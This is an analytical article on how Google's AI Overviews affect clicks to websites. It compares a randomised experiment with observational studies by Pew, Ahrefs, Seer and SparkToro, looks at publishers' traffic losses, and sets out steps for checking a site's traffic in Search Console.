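The table gives averages from the April draft. "Clicks to websites" means organic clicks from anywhere on the results page, including links inside the AI Overview. A zero-click search here is one without an organic click, even if the user clicked an ad.

| | AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an AI Overview** | | |
| Clicks to websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
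| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| Ad clicks per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **All other searches** | | |
| Clicks to websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |
| Ad clicks per search | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The June revision changed these numbers only slightly. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports in its revised abstract that AI Overviews reduced organic clicks by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches by 34.5% "conditional on appearing", so both percentages cover only searches that trigger an AI Overview. The second is a relative increase, from 54% of those searches to 73%.

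Across all searches, people made 0.52 clicks per search with AI Overviews and 0.64 without them, a difference of 19%. But the group without AI Overviews also clicked slightly more on searches that the extension didn't alter, probably by chance. Adjusting for those extra clicks gives a loss of about 16%.

If AI Overviews had no effect, a difference as large as the one on affected searches would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments. The size of the loss is less certain. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, those without AI Overviews made 7.6 more clicks each on affected searches, with a 95% range of about 3.6 to 11.5 based on the published standard error. Measured this way, AI Overviews reduced clicks to websites from those searches by roughly 18% to 42%.

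Nearly all of the loss in clicks came from searches with the AI Overview at the top of the page. More than 80% of searches that triggered an AI Overview showed it there. On these searches, the first organic result got 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23. When the AI Overview appeared lower down, clicks hardly changed. Moving AI Overviews down the page might therefore help websites, but Google chose the positions, and the searches where it placed them lower may have been different.

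According to PPC Land, 71% of searches in the experiment were informational, and AI Overviews clearly reduced clicks on these. For navigational searches, where someone is looking for a particular website, and transactional ones, such as shopping, Agarwal and Sen could not distinguish the effect from zero. They had far fewer of these searches, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

The experiment detected no effect on ad clicks, but it could easily have missed a drop of a tenth, which would matter a great deal to Alphabet. At 0.02 ad clicks per search, the 29,423 affected searches produced only about 600 ad clicks across both groups.

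The fall of 39.8% is a net figure, because it counts clicks on links inside AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen later wrote in ProMarket that those links supplied about 8% of all clicks. That is 3 to 10 clicks per 100 AI Overviews, depending on whether "all clicks" includes clicks from searches without an AI Overview. Google's "billions of clicks every week" would need a rate in about that range, so the experiment makes the claim more believable. It also shows that the links replace only part of the clicks that websites lose.

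### Why random assignment matters

The experiment randomly assigned who saw AI Overviews. Both groups searched during the same weeks, with the same version of Google and the same rival products available, so a large difference between them almost certainly came from the summaries. A website owner who compares clicks before and after AI Overviews arrived can't rule out other causes, such as a change in Google's rankings or readers moving to ChatGPT.

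Another problem with comparing searches with and without an AI Overview is that the kind of search that triggers one is more likely to end without a click anyway. The table's second column shows that when the summary is hidden, these searches end without a click 54% of the time, compared with 47% for other searches. Showing the summary raised the rate from 54% to 72%, an increase of 33%. Comparing only the rates in the first column, 72% and 50%, would give an increase of 44%. For the number of clicks, the same comparison gives nearly the right answer, but we know that only because of the experiment.

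### Better clicks and happier users?

Google's Reid has argued that AI Overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks". If so, people who didn't see AI Overviews should have made more of these short visits. Agarwal and Sen compared how often people in each group pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. PPC Land reported that none of the three measures differed meaningfully between the groups. The extension couldn't record whether visitors bought anything, so AI Overviews might still send websites better customers.

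Users rated Google equally well with and without AI Overviews, at around 4 out of 5 on all three questions. The survey could detect at least some differences, because people sent to AI Mode gave scores about a point lower. But in a podcast interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal said people may forget small conveniences by the end of two weeks. The ratings are good evidence against a large benefit, but they could easily miss a small one. For example, an AI Overview that saves someone 20 seconds could be useful without changing that person's opinion of Google.

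### How far the result applies

All participants used desktop computers. An AI Overview takes up more of the screen on a phone, which could make the loss of clicks larger, but phone users may also search for different things. Participants were paid volunteers in one country, and a different mix of users would give a different average because the effect varied between people. Hiding AI Overviews added about 0.32 clicks per affected search for people above the median age of 37 and 0.18 for the rest. It also added more for people who were comfortable with AI tools.

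The experiment hid AI Overviews, but if Google dropped them, it might bring back more of the short website extracts it often put at the top of the page before AI Overviews existed. These extracts also answer questions without a click, so the experiment may overstate how many clicks websites would regain.

The two-week experiment was too short to show how habits develop. Sen told Seufert that people might learn to scroll past AI Overviews, which would reduce the loss of clicks, or that Google might move towards AI Mode, which would increase it. Google has also made the links in AI Overviews more prominent since the experiment.

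The results for AI Mode are much less reliable. Participants sent to AI Mode clicked on 0.36 websites per search, compared with 0.52 on the normal page, even though Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search. But many participants removed the extension or found ways around it, and those who stayed may not have been typical. The test also forced every search into AI Mode, which few people would choose. AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October data (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*).

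Agarwal and Sen ran the closest thing to a replication themselves. After the two weeks, they swapped the first two groups, so that people who had seen AI Overviews no longer did, and vice versa. Sen told Seufert that the results were consistent, though only about 60% of participants had kept the extension. No other team appears to have published a randomised test of AI Overviews by early December 2026. Newer research has focused on single websites, such as Reddit in Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, and Wikipedia in Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*.

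### How many searches show an AI Overview

The total loss depends on how often AI Overviews appear, and published estimates range from about a fifth of searches to almost nine tenths. The early 2026 figures below are from Conductor (reported by Digital Applied, 2026), Ahrefs (reported by TechIntelPro) and BrightEdge (reported by SQ Magazine). The July figures are from Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026), and the September figures are from Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* (2026). The last row is from Semrush's *AI Overviews have nearly doubled across five commercial search modifiers*.

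| Who counted | When (2026) | What they counted | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen | January–February | Participants' own searches | 41% |
| Conductor | First quarter | 21.9 million searches | 25% |
| Ahrefs | First-quarter report | Keywords | 21% |
| BrightEdge | February | Tracked queries | about 48% |
| Similarweb | July | Queries | about 43% |
| Semrush | July | Queries | about 48% |
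| Ahrefs | September | US desktop results, keywords without a brand name | 78% |
| Ahrefs | 29 September | US desktop results, keywords with a brand name | 83% |
| DemandSphere | 29 September | Keywords with a brand name, all markets and devices | 82% |
| Semrush | October | Commercial keywords | 88% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each company counts. A list of keywords gives a rare phrase the same weight as one that millions of people type. In a 2025 Ahrefs study, AI Overviews appeared for 9.46% of keywords but 54.61% of searches by volume, according to Stan Ventures. Stox's *Insights From 55.8M AI Overviews Across 590M Searches*, Ahrefs' own summary of the same study, gives 12.5% to 16.5% for countries where Google had launched the feature.

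The reported share of searches with AI Overviews also depends on which searches are tracked. In a test of 160 queries, Spiegel Research Center's *Google AI Overviews Decoded* found AI Overviews on 98% of informational queries and none of the transactional ones. The first-quarter Ahrefs report found them on 46.4% of queries with seven or more words and 9.5% of single-word queries. A company that tracks mostly long questions will therefore report a high share even if its data are accurate.

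Timing explains some of the rest, because Google changes its policy quickly. The share Semrush measured fell from about 25% in July 2025 to 16% that November, and had tripled by July 2026.

The latest expansion reached searches for company names. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) reports that about 27% of these searches showed an AI Overview for most of the month, and 90.5% did on 27 September. Ahrefs searched for the names of 100 global brands each week and found AI Overviews on 5 of 98 usable pages on 1 July and on 63 of 100 on 30 September. Much of that rise had come by 9 September, so the two trackers also differ on when the expansion happened. Among commercial searches, the share of review keywords with an AI Overview rose from 30% to 89% in a year, according to Rijo's *Google AI Overviews now hit 88% of tracked commercial keywords, Semrush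 finds* (2026).

Search Engine Journal points out that each Ahrefs result is a page the company collected, not a search someone made, so these autumn counts don't show that 80% or 90% of real searches now produce an AI Overview. Around half was a reasonable estimate of the share in mid-2026. It is probably higher now, and 83% is a useful high estimate.

### How much more people would have to search

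If AI Overviews appear on a share *p* of searches and remove 39.8% of the clicks there, the average search loses *p* × 39.8% of its clicks. To keep total clicks unchanged, the number of searches has to grow by

1 ÷ (1 − 0.398 × *p*) − 1.

| Share of searches with an AI Overview | Clicks lost per search, on average | Growth in searches needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 41% (the experiment) | 16% | 20% |
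| 50% | 20% | 25% |
| 83% | 33% | 49% |
| 100% | 40% | 66% |

This assumes that all searches would produce equally many clicks without AI Overviews, which was nearly true in the experiment (0.61 and 0.66). It also assumes that AI Overviews reduce clicks equally wherever they appear. That is doubtful for the newest ones, since someone who searches for a company's name often wants its website and will click anyway. If AI Overviews reduced clicks only on the first half of searches to get them, break-even growth would stay at 25% even with 83% coverage.

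The third assumption, that the extra searches are as likely as the old ones to lead to a website, favours Google. If the extra searches produce half as many clicks each, the required growth in searches doubles.

Only growth in searches caused by AI Overviews can count towards these targets, so Pichai's report of the fastest query growth in five years wouldn't settle the matter even if he had given a number. The closest figure Google has given for growth caused by AI Overviews is an increase of over 10% in use of Search for the kinds of query that show them. If there were 10% more of those searches and 39.8% fewer clicks on each, websites would still lose about 34% of their clicks from them.

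In the experiment, people who saw AI Overviews made 98 searches each over the two weeks, and people who didn't made 93. The 5% difference is in Google's favour but could easily be due to chance. The 95% range is from about 12 fewer searches to 22 more, and about 18 more would have been enough to break even. The search count alone therefore can't rule out Google's argument.

The click totals are stronger evidence against it. Each person's affected searches lost 7.6 clicks, even after counting clicks from any extra searches of that kind. To offset that loss, AI Overviews would have had to lead people to make other searches that produced 7.6 more clicks. Agarwal and Sen estimated that those other searches lost about one click, and even the top of the 95% range is a gain of only 6.5.

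The experiment could still have missed more gradual growth. People may bring more questions to Google over several years as they learn what it can answer, and hiding AI Overviews for two weeks wouldn't undo that habit. AI Overviews may also have kept some people from moving to a chatbot, but the experiment couldn't measure this because it included only people who already used Google as their main search engine. Google could measure both effects by withholding AI Overviews from a random group of users for a year or more.

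## How to read the other click studies

Researchers who observed people's searches, without controlling who saw an AI Overview, have reported click rates 40% to 60% lower when one appears. The randomised experiment also found a large loss, so they are right that AI Overviews reduce clicks. But the higher figures either cover only the top result or don't adjust for the kinds of search that never drew many clicks. None of these studies shows whether Google sends fewer clicks to the web in total. News publishers have lost a third or more of their Google traffic in a year, which is probably too much for AI Overviews alone to explain.

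### Pew's 8% and 15%

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 900 American adults who let a survey panel track their browsing. They made 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, and 18% of those produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a link inside the summary on another 1% of those visits, which brings the total click rate with a summary to 9%, 40% lower than the rate without one.

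That is almost exactly the experiment's result, but partly by luck, because Pew's two groups contain different kinds of search. Google showed a summary on 60% of searches that began with a question word and on only 8% of searches of one or two words. The experiment showed that searches that trigger a summary draw somewhat fewer clicks even without one, and Pew's raw rates are not adjusted for this.

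Pew also didn't see the results pages its panel saw. It had the address of each page people visited, so in April it reran the searches, one to seven weeks after the originals, and checked whether a summary appeared. If Google had added or dropped a summary in the meantime, Pew put the search in the wrong group. Random errors like this make the gap in click rates look smaller than it was. Pew counted a click only if the next page someone visited matched a link on the rerun results page, so it probably missed clicks on results that had since changed. That may help explain why its click rates are so low compared with the experiment, where 46% of the affected searches led to a click when the extension hid the AI Overview.

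A Google spokesperson immediately criticized Pew's study for "a flawed methodology and skewed query-set that is not representative of Search traffic", according to MediaPost's *Google Hits Back At Pew Report*. The complaint about the queries is weak as it stands, because Pew used the searches its panel made instead of choosing a list, and Google gave no figures to show that other people search differently.

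Google's more specific objection was that Pew counted clicks on only the first three links in each summary. This is a real flaw, but it can't explain the gap between 9% and 15%, because the uncounted links would have needed six times as many clicks as the first three to close it. The flaw matters more when testing Google's claim of "billions of clicks every week", because it makes Pew's 1% click rate for summary links too low.

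The spokesperson added that Google had seen no significant drop in aggregate web traffic. Pew didn't measure aggregate traffic, so its findings and Google's claim could both be right. MediaPost made a different mistake, reporting that 58% of searches produced a summary, when Pew found that 58% of *people* saw at least one during the month.

### Ahrefs' forecast for the top result

Ahrefs, which sells software for tracking search rankings, tried to account for differences between kinds of search. In *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*, Law (2026) took 150,000 keywords that showed an AI Overview in December 2025 and 150,000 informational keywords that did not. Law then compared the top result's desktop click-through rate with the rate in December 2023, before AI Overviews existed.

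| | December 2023 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords without an AI Overview | 7.57% | 3.89% | −49% |
| Keywords with an AI Overview | 7.26% | 1.57% | −78% |

The forecasting step assumes that, without AI Overviews, both groups would have declined in the same proportion:

7.26% × (3.89 ÷ 7.57) = 3.73%.

The actual rate was 1.57%, which is 58% below the forecast. This comparison is much better than comparing 1.57% with 3.89%, because it accounts for where each group started. It still assumes equal decline, but Google chose which keywords got an AI Overview and may have chosen ones that were losing clicks faster for other reasons.

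Law's calculation doesn't support the further claim that Google now "keeps" 58 of every 100 clicks a top page could historically earn. For every 100 clicks in December 2023, the same number of impressions would later yield 51 clicks at the forecast rate and 22 at the actual rate. AI Overviews therefore account for about 30 of the 78 lost clicks. The rest were lost to whatever halved the rate on the other keywords, which Law suggests was older features that answer questions on Google's page.

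Some of that general decline may never have happened. Google's *Data anomalies in Search Console* acknowledges that an error made impression counts wrong from 13 May 2025 to 27 April 2026. A spokesperson confirmed to Goodwin, in *Google is fixing a Search Console bug that inflated impression counts*, that the counts were too high. Click counts were correct, so the error made click-through rates too low. Google won't repair the old data, as its search advocate John Mueller confirmed in a post covered by Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Fixed The 50 Week Data Logging Issue* (2026).

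Ahrefs used Search Console data from the middle of that period. If the error inflated impressions by the same percentage in both groups, it doesn't change the 58% figure. If it inflated them by 20% more on keywords with an AI Overview, the true loss would be about 50%. Google has not published the size of the error, so nobody outside the company can correct for it.

The meaning of "top result" may also have changed between the two dates. Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?* says that an AI Overview takes up one position and that every link inside it gets that position, so when the overview is at the top, several pages can be in position one. Suppose three pages share that position and get a total of six clicks from 100 searches. Their combined click rate is 2%, because the three pages have 300 impressions in total, whereas a single page with the same six clicks would have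 a rate of 6%. If Ahrefs' data mix cited links with ordinary top results, the rate could fall even if the number of clicks stayed the same.

Even an accurate figure for the top result would overstate the loss for the whole page, because by Law's method the loss shrinks steadily further down, to 51% in second place and 19% in tenth. Ahrefs' *New Research*, a press release based on Law's data, nevertheless said in its headline that AI Overviews "cost websites 58% of their clicks". The experiment allows a closer comparison with the top-result figure, since its first organic result lost about 48% of its clicks when the AI Overview was at the top.

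Reid's objection that outside reports blame AI for earlier changes in traffic doesn't work well against this study, which tries to account for such changes directly by subtracting the decline on other keywords.

### How a rate can halve while clicks hold

A click-through rate can fall just because impressions rise. The best illustration is *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive that covers 53 brands, 5.47 million queries and 2.43 billion organic impressions from January 2025 to February 2026. The table shows informational queries where Google's AI Overview linked to the brand's own site.

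| 2025 | Impressions | Clicks | Clicks per impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 15.8 million | 398,798 | 2.52% |
| October | 33.1 million | 400,271 | 1.21% |
| November | 39.5 million | 301,783 | 0.76% |

In October the click-through rate fell by 52% because Google showed the brands' links twice as often as in September, while clicks rose only slightly. A brand that looked only at the rate would have thought it had lost half its visitors.

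In November, impressions rose another 19% but clicks fell 25%, so the brands did lose visitors that month. Seer Interactive summarises the whole episode as impressions doubling "while clicks stayed flat", which is true only of October.

Seer couldn't say why impressions jumped. Brands may have earned links in more AI Overviews, or Google may have changed how it picks sources. The Search Console error could also explain the jump, but it had begun five months earlier, so it would have had to worsen suddenly. The click counts are reliable whatever the cause.

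Seer expected rates to keep falling in 2026, but they rose. On queries with an AI Overview, the organic rate climbed from 1.3% in December to 2.4% in February. Google hadn't yet fixed the error, so the fix can't explain the rise. Search Engine Journal cites some support from Advanced Web Ranking, whose first-quarter data showed higher rates for the top five desktop positions but a lower rate for the top mobile position. Two months of data are too few to call this a recovery, but Seer's December low is incomplete without the February figure.

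The rate on queries without an AI Overview rose too, from 2.8% to 3.8% over the 14 months. Seer's best guess is that AI Overviews spread to searches that seldom led to clicks, so the searches left without one were those that led to clicks more often. But Seer labelled each query once, from its latest snapshot, and applied that label to every earlier month. No query moved between groups, so the explanation doesn't work, at least in that simple form.

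The study also found that, per million impressions on informational queries, brands got about 20,700 clicks when the AI Overview linked to them, 9,400 when it didn't, and 33,500 when there was no AI Overview. Website owners often take these figures as advice, but they don't establish that earning a link doubles a site's clicks. In its previous study, from November 2025, Seer Interactive warned that well-known brands may attract both more links and more clicks.

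### Searches that drew few clicks anyway

The previous study also shows how much the choice of searches can distort a result. It followed 3,119 informational search terms from 42 clients. In September 2025, terms with an AI Overview had an organic click-through rate of 0.61%, which was 62% lower than the 1.62% for the rest. That gap may not all be due to AI Overviews, because the terms that had one in September 2025 already had a lower rate in June 2024, at 1.76% against 2.74%.

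Ahrefs' forecasting step can correct for this. If the first group's rate had fallen in proportion to the second's, it would have been 1.76% × (1.62 ÷ 2.74) = 1.04%. The actual rate of 0.61% is 41% lower. Correcting for the starting gap therefore removes a third of the apparent effect and brings Seer's figure close to the experiment's 39.8%. The match is not proof, because AI Overviews had launched in the United States a month before June 2024 and some of these terms may already have shown them.

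The size of the starting gap depends heavily on which searches a researcher compares.

| Comparison | Searches that get an AI Overview | Other searches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seer, June 2024, clicks per impression | 1.76% | 2.74% | 36% |
| Ahrefs, December 2023, clicks per impression | 7.26% | 7.57% | 4% |
| The experiment, AI Overviews hidden, clicks per search | 0.61 | 0.66 | 8% |

Ahrefs kept its starting gap small by choosing only informational keywords for its comparison group. Pew has no earlier period to compare with, so its starting gap is unknown. If that gap was as large as Seer's, most of the difference between 9% and 15% would have existed without any summaries.

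### Two thirds of searches without a click

SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) covers all searches, with or without an AI Overview. Rand Fishkin, SparkToro's co-founder, used the data company Similarweb's panel of American internet users. From January to April 2026, 68.01% of their Google searches ended without a click, compared with 60.45% in 2024.

The panel covers browsers on computers and phones but not Google's own search app, where Fishkin expects even fewer clicks. Fishkin weighted the results two-thirds mobile and one-third desktop, and treated ten seconds without activity on a phone as the end of a search session. Both choices are reasonable, and they affect the result.

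News reports give different figures for how many clicks reach the open web per 1,000 searches. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows* gives 232, while Search Engine Roundtable gives 276. A table in a follow-up SparkToro post settles the discrepancy, putting the American figure at 231. It shows that 32.0% of searches led to a click and that 72.3% of those clicks went to organic or paid results, so 0.320 × 0.723 = 0.231.

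The 276 is probably a mistake. Unpaid links to the open web received about two thirds of all clicks in 2026, and someone seems to have applied that share to the 2024 click rate of 41.5%, which gives just under 27.7%. Applying it to the 2026 click rate of 32.0% gives 21.3%.

The most useful number for website owners is about 213 organic clicks per 1,000 searches, which is the 231 minus clicks on ads. Using it lowers the earlier estimate of the clicks Search sends from about 22 billion a week to about 20 billion. Applying an American rate to the whole world is less risky than it sounds, at least for rich countries, because the rates in SparkToro's other five countries range from 232 in the United Kingdom to 287 in Germany.

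The 32% includes clicks on ads and visits to YouTube, Google Maps and other Google services, so roughly 77% of searches send nobody to an outside site. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* misreads the remaining 68% as the share of searches that didn't lead to a publicly available website.

The change since 2024 is the study's weakest part, because Fishkin got the earlier data from a different company, Datos, with a different panel. He calls the long-term chart "a bit of apples and oranges". One sign of the mismatch is that searches without a click rose by 7.56 points, while searches with a click fell by 9.51 points. Those changes should be equal if every search either ends in a click or doesn't.

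Fishkin writes that AI Overviews "almost certainly" drove the increase. Search Engine Land's *Google zero-click searches hit 68% in early 2026* points out that the study doesn't isolate their effect, and SparkToro's inputs suggest they caused only part of the increase. Fishkin assumes that AI Overviews appear on just over 20% of searches and cut clicks on those searches by nearly 60%. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 12%, roughly half of the 22.9% fall in the click rate. The same calculation with the experiment's figures gives 16%. AI Mode can't explain the rest, because only 0.34% of searches in the study reached it.

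Google's older objection to zero-click figures, that people often refine a search before they click, is a strong one here. The 68% zero-click share is made up of 39% of searches after which people stopped and 29% after which they searched again. The second group grew by 7.2 points between the two studies, which accounts for nearly all of the rise in zero-click searches.

That pattern is odd if AI Overviews were the main cause, because an answer on the page should lead more people to stop. In Pew's data, people ended their session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one. Either AI Overviews also prompt many new searches, as Google says, or the two panels recorded behaviour differently.

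### Publishers' losses

Publishers can count visitors from Google directly, without a panel or a list of keywords. Chartbeat, which sells audience-tracking software to publishers, found that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025 (Tobitt, 2026, *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*). By September 2026 the annual decline had reached 40%, according to *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026). Southern reported in November that the publisher Ziff Davis put the fall in its own organic Google referrals at about 37% (2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

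The first of these figures compares traffic with an unusual month a year earlier, a problem that also affects Alphabet's growth rates. The American presidential election was in November 2024. Tobitt also reports that Google search traffic was down only 21% since May 2023. If both figures cover the same sites, traffic in November 2024 was about 18% above its May 2023 level (0.79 ÷ 0.67 = 1.18), so part of the later fall was a return to normal. The 40% figure reported in September 2026 can't be explained this way, because there was no such election the year before.

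The experiment's 39.8% gives a rough limit on how much of that decline AI Overviews could have caused. To cut a publisher's search traffic by 40% in one year, AI Overviews would have had to spread from none of its searches to all of them, but they were already common in 2025. News sites may lose more clicks than average, especially on phones, which the experiment didn't cover. Even so, something else probably contributed to the decline.

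A site's search traffic can fall for reasons other than AI Overviews. Google changes its rankings, interest in the news rises and falls, and some people now ask a chatbot instead of searching. UCLA Anderson Review describes research linking chatbot use to fewer web searches. It also mentions that Business Insider's organic search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, a period that began two years before AI Overviews launched. Reid's complaint about declines that predate AI features is fair in a case like this.

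The losses also vary by publisher size. Search Engine Land's *Small publisher search traffic fell 60% over two years* reports that search referrals fell 60% over that period for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 pageviews a day, 47% for medium-sized sites and 22% for sites with more than 100,000. AI Overviews could reduce traffic more at small sites if those sites mostly answer simple questions, but a ranking system that increasingly favours well-known names would produce the same pattern.

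Figures for total traffic are less useful because they include visitors from every source. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows that visits to top American news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, but that period starts at the election peak. Average weekly pageviews fell only 6% between 2024 and 2025 across all the publishers Chartbeat measures. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) attributes that drop to ordinary causes, such as a year with fewer elections.

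Search's share of a site's traffic can fall without any loss of search visitors. *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reported that search engines supplied 12% of those publishers' pageviews in the third quarter, down from a year earlier. But if a site gets 120 of its 800 visits from search and then gains 200 visits from newsletters, search's share drops from 15% to 12%. A stable share doesn't show that the number of visits was stable, either. In August 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) presented a stable search share as the first outside support for Google's claims, but that share also included visits from Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles.

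Publishers' losses are also consistent with Google's claim that total clicks are stable. In Pew's data, news websites accounted for only about 5% of ordinary results. If they received 5% of clicks and lost 40% of those, total clicks would fall by 2%, and gains for forums or video sites could easily offset that.

### Who publishes the numbers

Apart from Pew, most of these researchers sell something related to their findings. Ahrefs promotes its tool for monitoring AI Overviews in the same press release as its 58% figure. Seer advises brands on getting links in AI answers. Fishkin recommends "zero-click marketing" and is publishing a book about it. All three benefit commercially from alarming numbers. That doesn't make their data wrong, and Ahrefs and Seer both published enough detail for others to find the problems described here. Google, whose commercial interest is far larger, has published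 much less detail.

Their samples also reflect their businesses, so neither resembles the web as a whole. Seer studied brands that pay for search marketing, and Chartbeat counts visits to its customers' sites.

The studies support each other less than readers might expect from their number. Fishkin relies on Ahrefs' estimate to explain the rise in zero-click searches, and Law cites Seer as confirmation. Both Ahrefs and Seer used Search Console impressions from the months when Google was overcounting them.

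Pew, Ahrefs and Seer used different data, yet all found fewer clicks where an AI Overview appears. The experiment confirms that AI Overviews cause at least part of the difference, and it is a better guide to the size of the effect. Only SparkToro's rate helps much in estimating Google's total clicks, and only when combined with a count of searches.

| Source | What it measures | Main weakness | Bearing on Google's total clicks |
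|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Share of page visits that lead to a click, with and without a summary | Different kinds of search in the two groups | None without the number of searches |
| Law | Clicks per impression for the top desktop result | Assumes equal decline in both groups; faulty impression counts | None, since it covers one position |
| Seer Interactive | Clicks and impressions for 53 brands | Commercial sample; faulty impression counts | None beyond those brands |
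| SparkToro | Share of US searches that end in any click | Different panel in 2024; leaves out Google's app | Indirect: gives an estimate when multiplied by total searches |
| Chartbeat, reported by Southern | Visits from Google to publishers' sites | Can't separate AI features from other causes | Small, since news is a minor part of Search |
| Ziff Davis, reported by Southern | One publisher's organic visits from Google | A single company | None |
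| Flynn and Fischer | Visits to top US news sites from all sources | Starts at an election peak | None |

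## What a website owner can check, and what Google would have to publish

Website owners can now see how many clicks they get from Google's AI features, but not how many they would get if those features didn't exist. Google added the click figures to Search Console on 1 December 2026, two days before a British deadline for providing them. Owners can learn more by taking part of a site out of AI answers and seeing how its traffic changes. Outsiders still can't check Google's worldwide total of "billions of clicks every week", and the British rules don't require Google to publish the figures they would need to do so.

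### What the Search Console report shows

Google began testing the AI report in June 2026 with a small group of website owners in the United Kingdom, according to its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. All sites worldwide had the report by 31 August, according to *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (Southern, 2026). The table shows what has changed since the launch.

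| | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions by page, country, device and date | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks and click-through rate | No | Yes |
| What people searched for | No | Announced, grouped by topic |
| The site's "AI impression share" | No | Announced |
| Separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode | No | No |

Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* that the two announced items were still to come when Google released the click data.

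The report's chart counts impressions by site, while its table of pages counts them by page. If an AI answer links to three pages of one site, the chart shows one impression and the table shows three. One click would then give a click-through rate of 100% in the chart and 33% across the table. Google explains this on its help page, and owners should use the same method throughout.

Search Console's main performance report also includes AI clicks in its totals, so owners can subtract them to see how many clicks came from the rest of the results page. Wilson-Beales advises against doing this for Discover, because Google doesn't say whether the main totals there include AI figures. Owners have to export the AI data by hand, since other software can't yet collect it automatically.

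A site's overall click-through rate can mislead even when every count is right. *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages* (Southern, 2026) reports that AI features had a lower click-through rate than regular results across whole sites, but a higher rate when the same pages were compared, for every page type except homepages. These invented figures show how that can happen.

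| | Ordinary impressions | Ordinary clicks | Rate | AI impressions | AI clicks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Articles | 9,000 | 90 | 1% | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% |
| Whole site | 10,000 | 390 | 3.9% | 10,100 | 160 | 1.6% |

Articles here have a higher click rate in AI answers than in ordinary results, yet the rate for the site as a whole seems much lower in AI answers. People who search for a site by name usually click on its homepage, which raises the average for ordinary results. Southern's earlier check of ten sites compared combined rates, so it may have hidden the same pattern.

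### Checking one site

An owner who wants to know whether AI answers are reducing traffic could work through these steps:

1. Compare the last three months with the same months a year earlier. Search Console can set this up from a typed request, as Google's *Streamline your Search Console analysis with the new AI-powered configuration* (2025) explains.
2. Separate searches for the site's own name from the rest. Search Console does this automatically for larger sites, but Google's *Insights report* warns that its AI may mislabel some queries. Filtering for the name by hand also works.
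3. Sort the remaining clicks by the page they led to, such as guides for people with questions and product pages for people who want to buy. Sorting by query would miss many clicks, because Search Console lists at most 1,000 queries and hides rare ones, according to Google's *Performance report (Search results)*.
4. Look up the AI clicks for the same pages.
5. Check the result against the site's own analytics or server logs, which record visits arriving from Google.

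Clicks are safer than impressions for the first step, because an error in Search Console's impression data will distort year-over-year comparisons until late April 2027.

Take an invented shop that sells running shoes and publishes guides to choosing them. Its clicks from Google Search are as follows.

| | Sept–Nov 2025 | Sept–Nov 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the shop's name | 15,000 | 15,800 | +5% |
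| Other searches, to product pages | 10,000 | 9,500 | −5% |
| Other searches, to guides | 25,000 | 16,250 | −35% |
| All clicks | 50,000 | 41,550 | −17% |

Clicks fell 17% overall, but much more on the guides. If clicks to guides had fallen only as much as clicks to product pages, the guides would have had 23,750 clicks. They had 7,500 fewer, a shortfall of 32%. AI answers are a likely cause, since the randomised experiment found a clear loss of clicks on informational searches and no detectable loss on shopping searches.

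Suppose the AI report shows that 3,500 of the guides' clicks came through AI answers. That figure does not subtract any clicks lost to AI answers, and the guides still had 8,750 fewer clicks than a year earlier.

The shop's server logs show visits from Google to the guides falling from 23,000 to 15,000, also a drop of 35%. The two counts rarely match, so the percentage change matters more than the totals. If the logs had shown no drop, the owner would have had reason to suspect a problem with the data. The logs also show that orders from Google visitors fell only 2%, because few people who read the guides bought shoes. The same loss of readers would hurt a publisher that depends on advertising far more.

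Several other things could produce similar figures:

| What happened | How it could mislead the owner | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A seasonal or one-off event, such as a marathon, fell in only one of the periods | Lower interest looks like lost clicks | Several years of data, and related pages |
| Google ranked the guides lower | A ranking loss looks like an AI effect | Whether clicks fell within days of a Google update |
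| Google linked to the guides in more AI answers | Impressions rise, so the click-through rate falls | The number of clicks |
| People read about the shop in an AI answer, then searched for its name | The loss on guides looks larger than it is | Growth in searches for the name |

The second row matters for autumn 2026, because Search Engine Land reported that Google's August spam update had hit rankings harder than normal.

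Searches for a company's name have also become a less reliable benchmark. AI Overviews spread to most of them in September 2026, so these searches may now be losing clicks to AI answers too.

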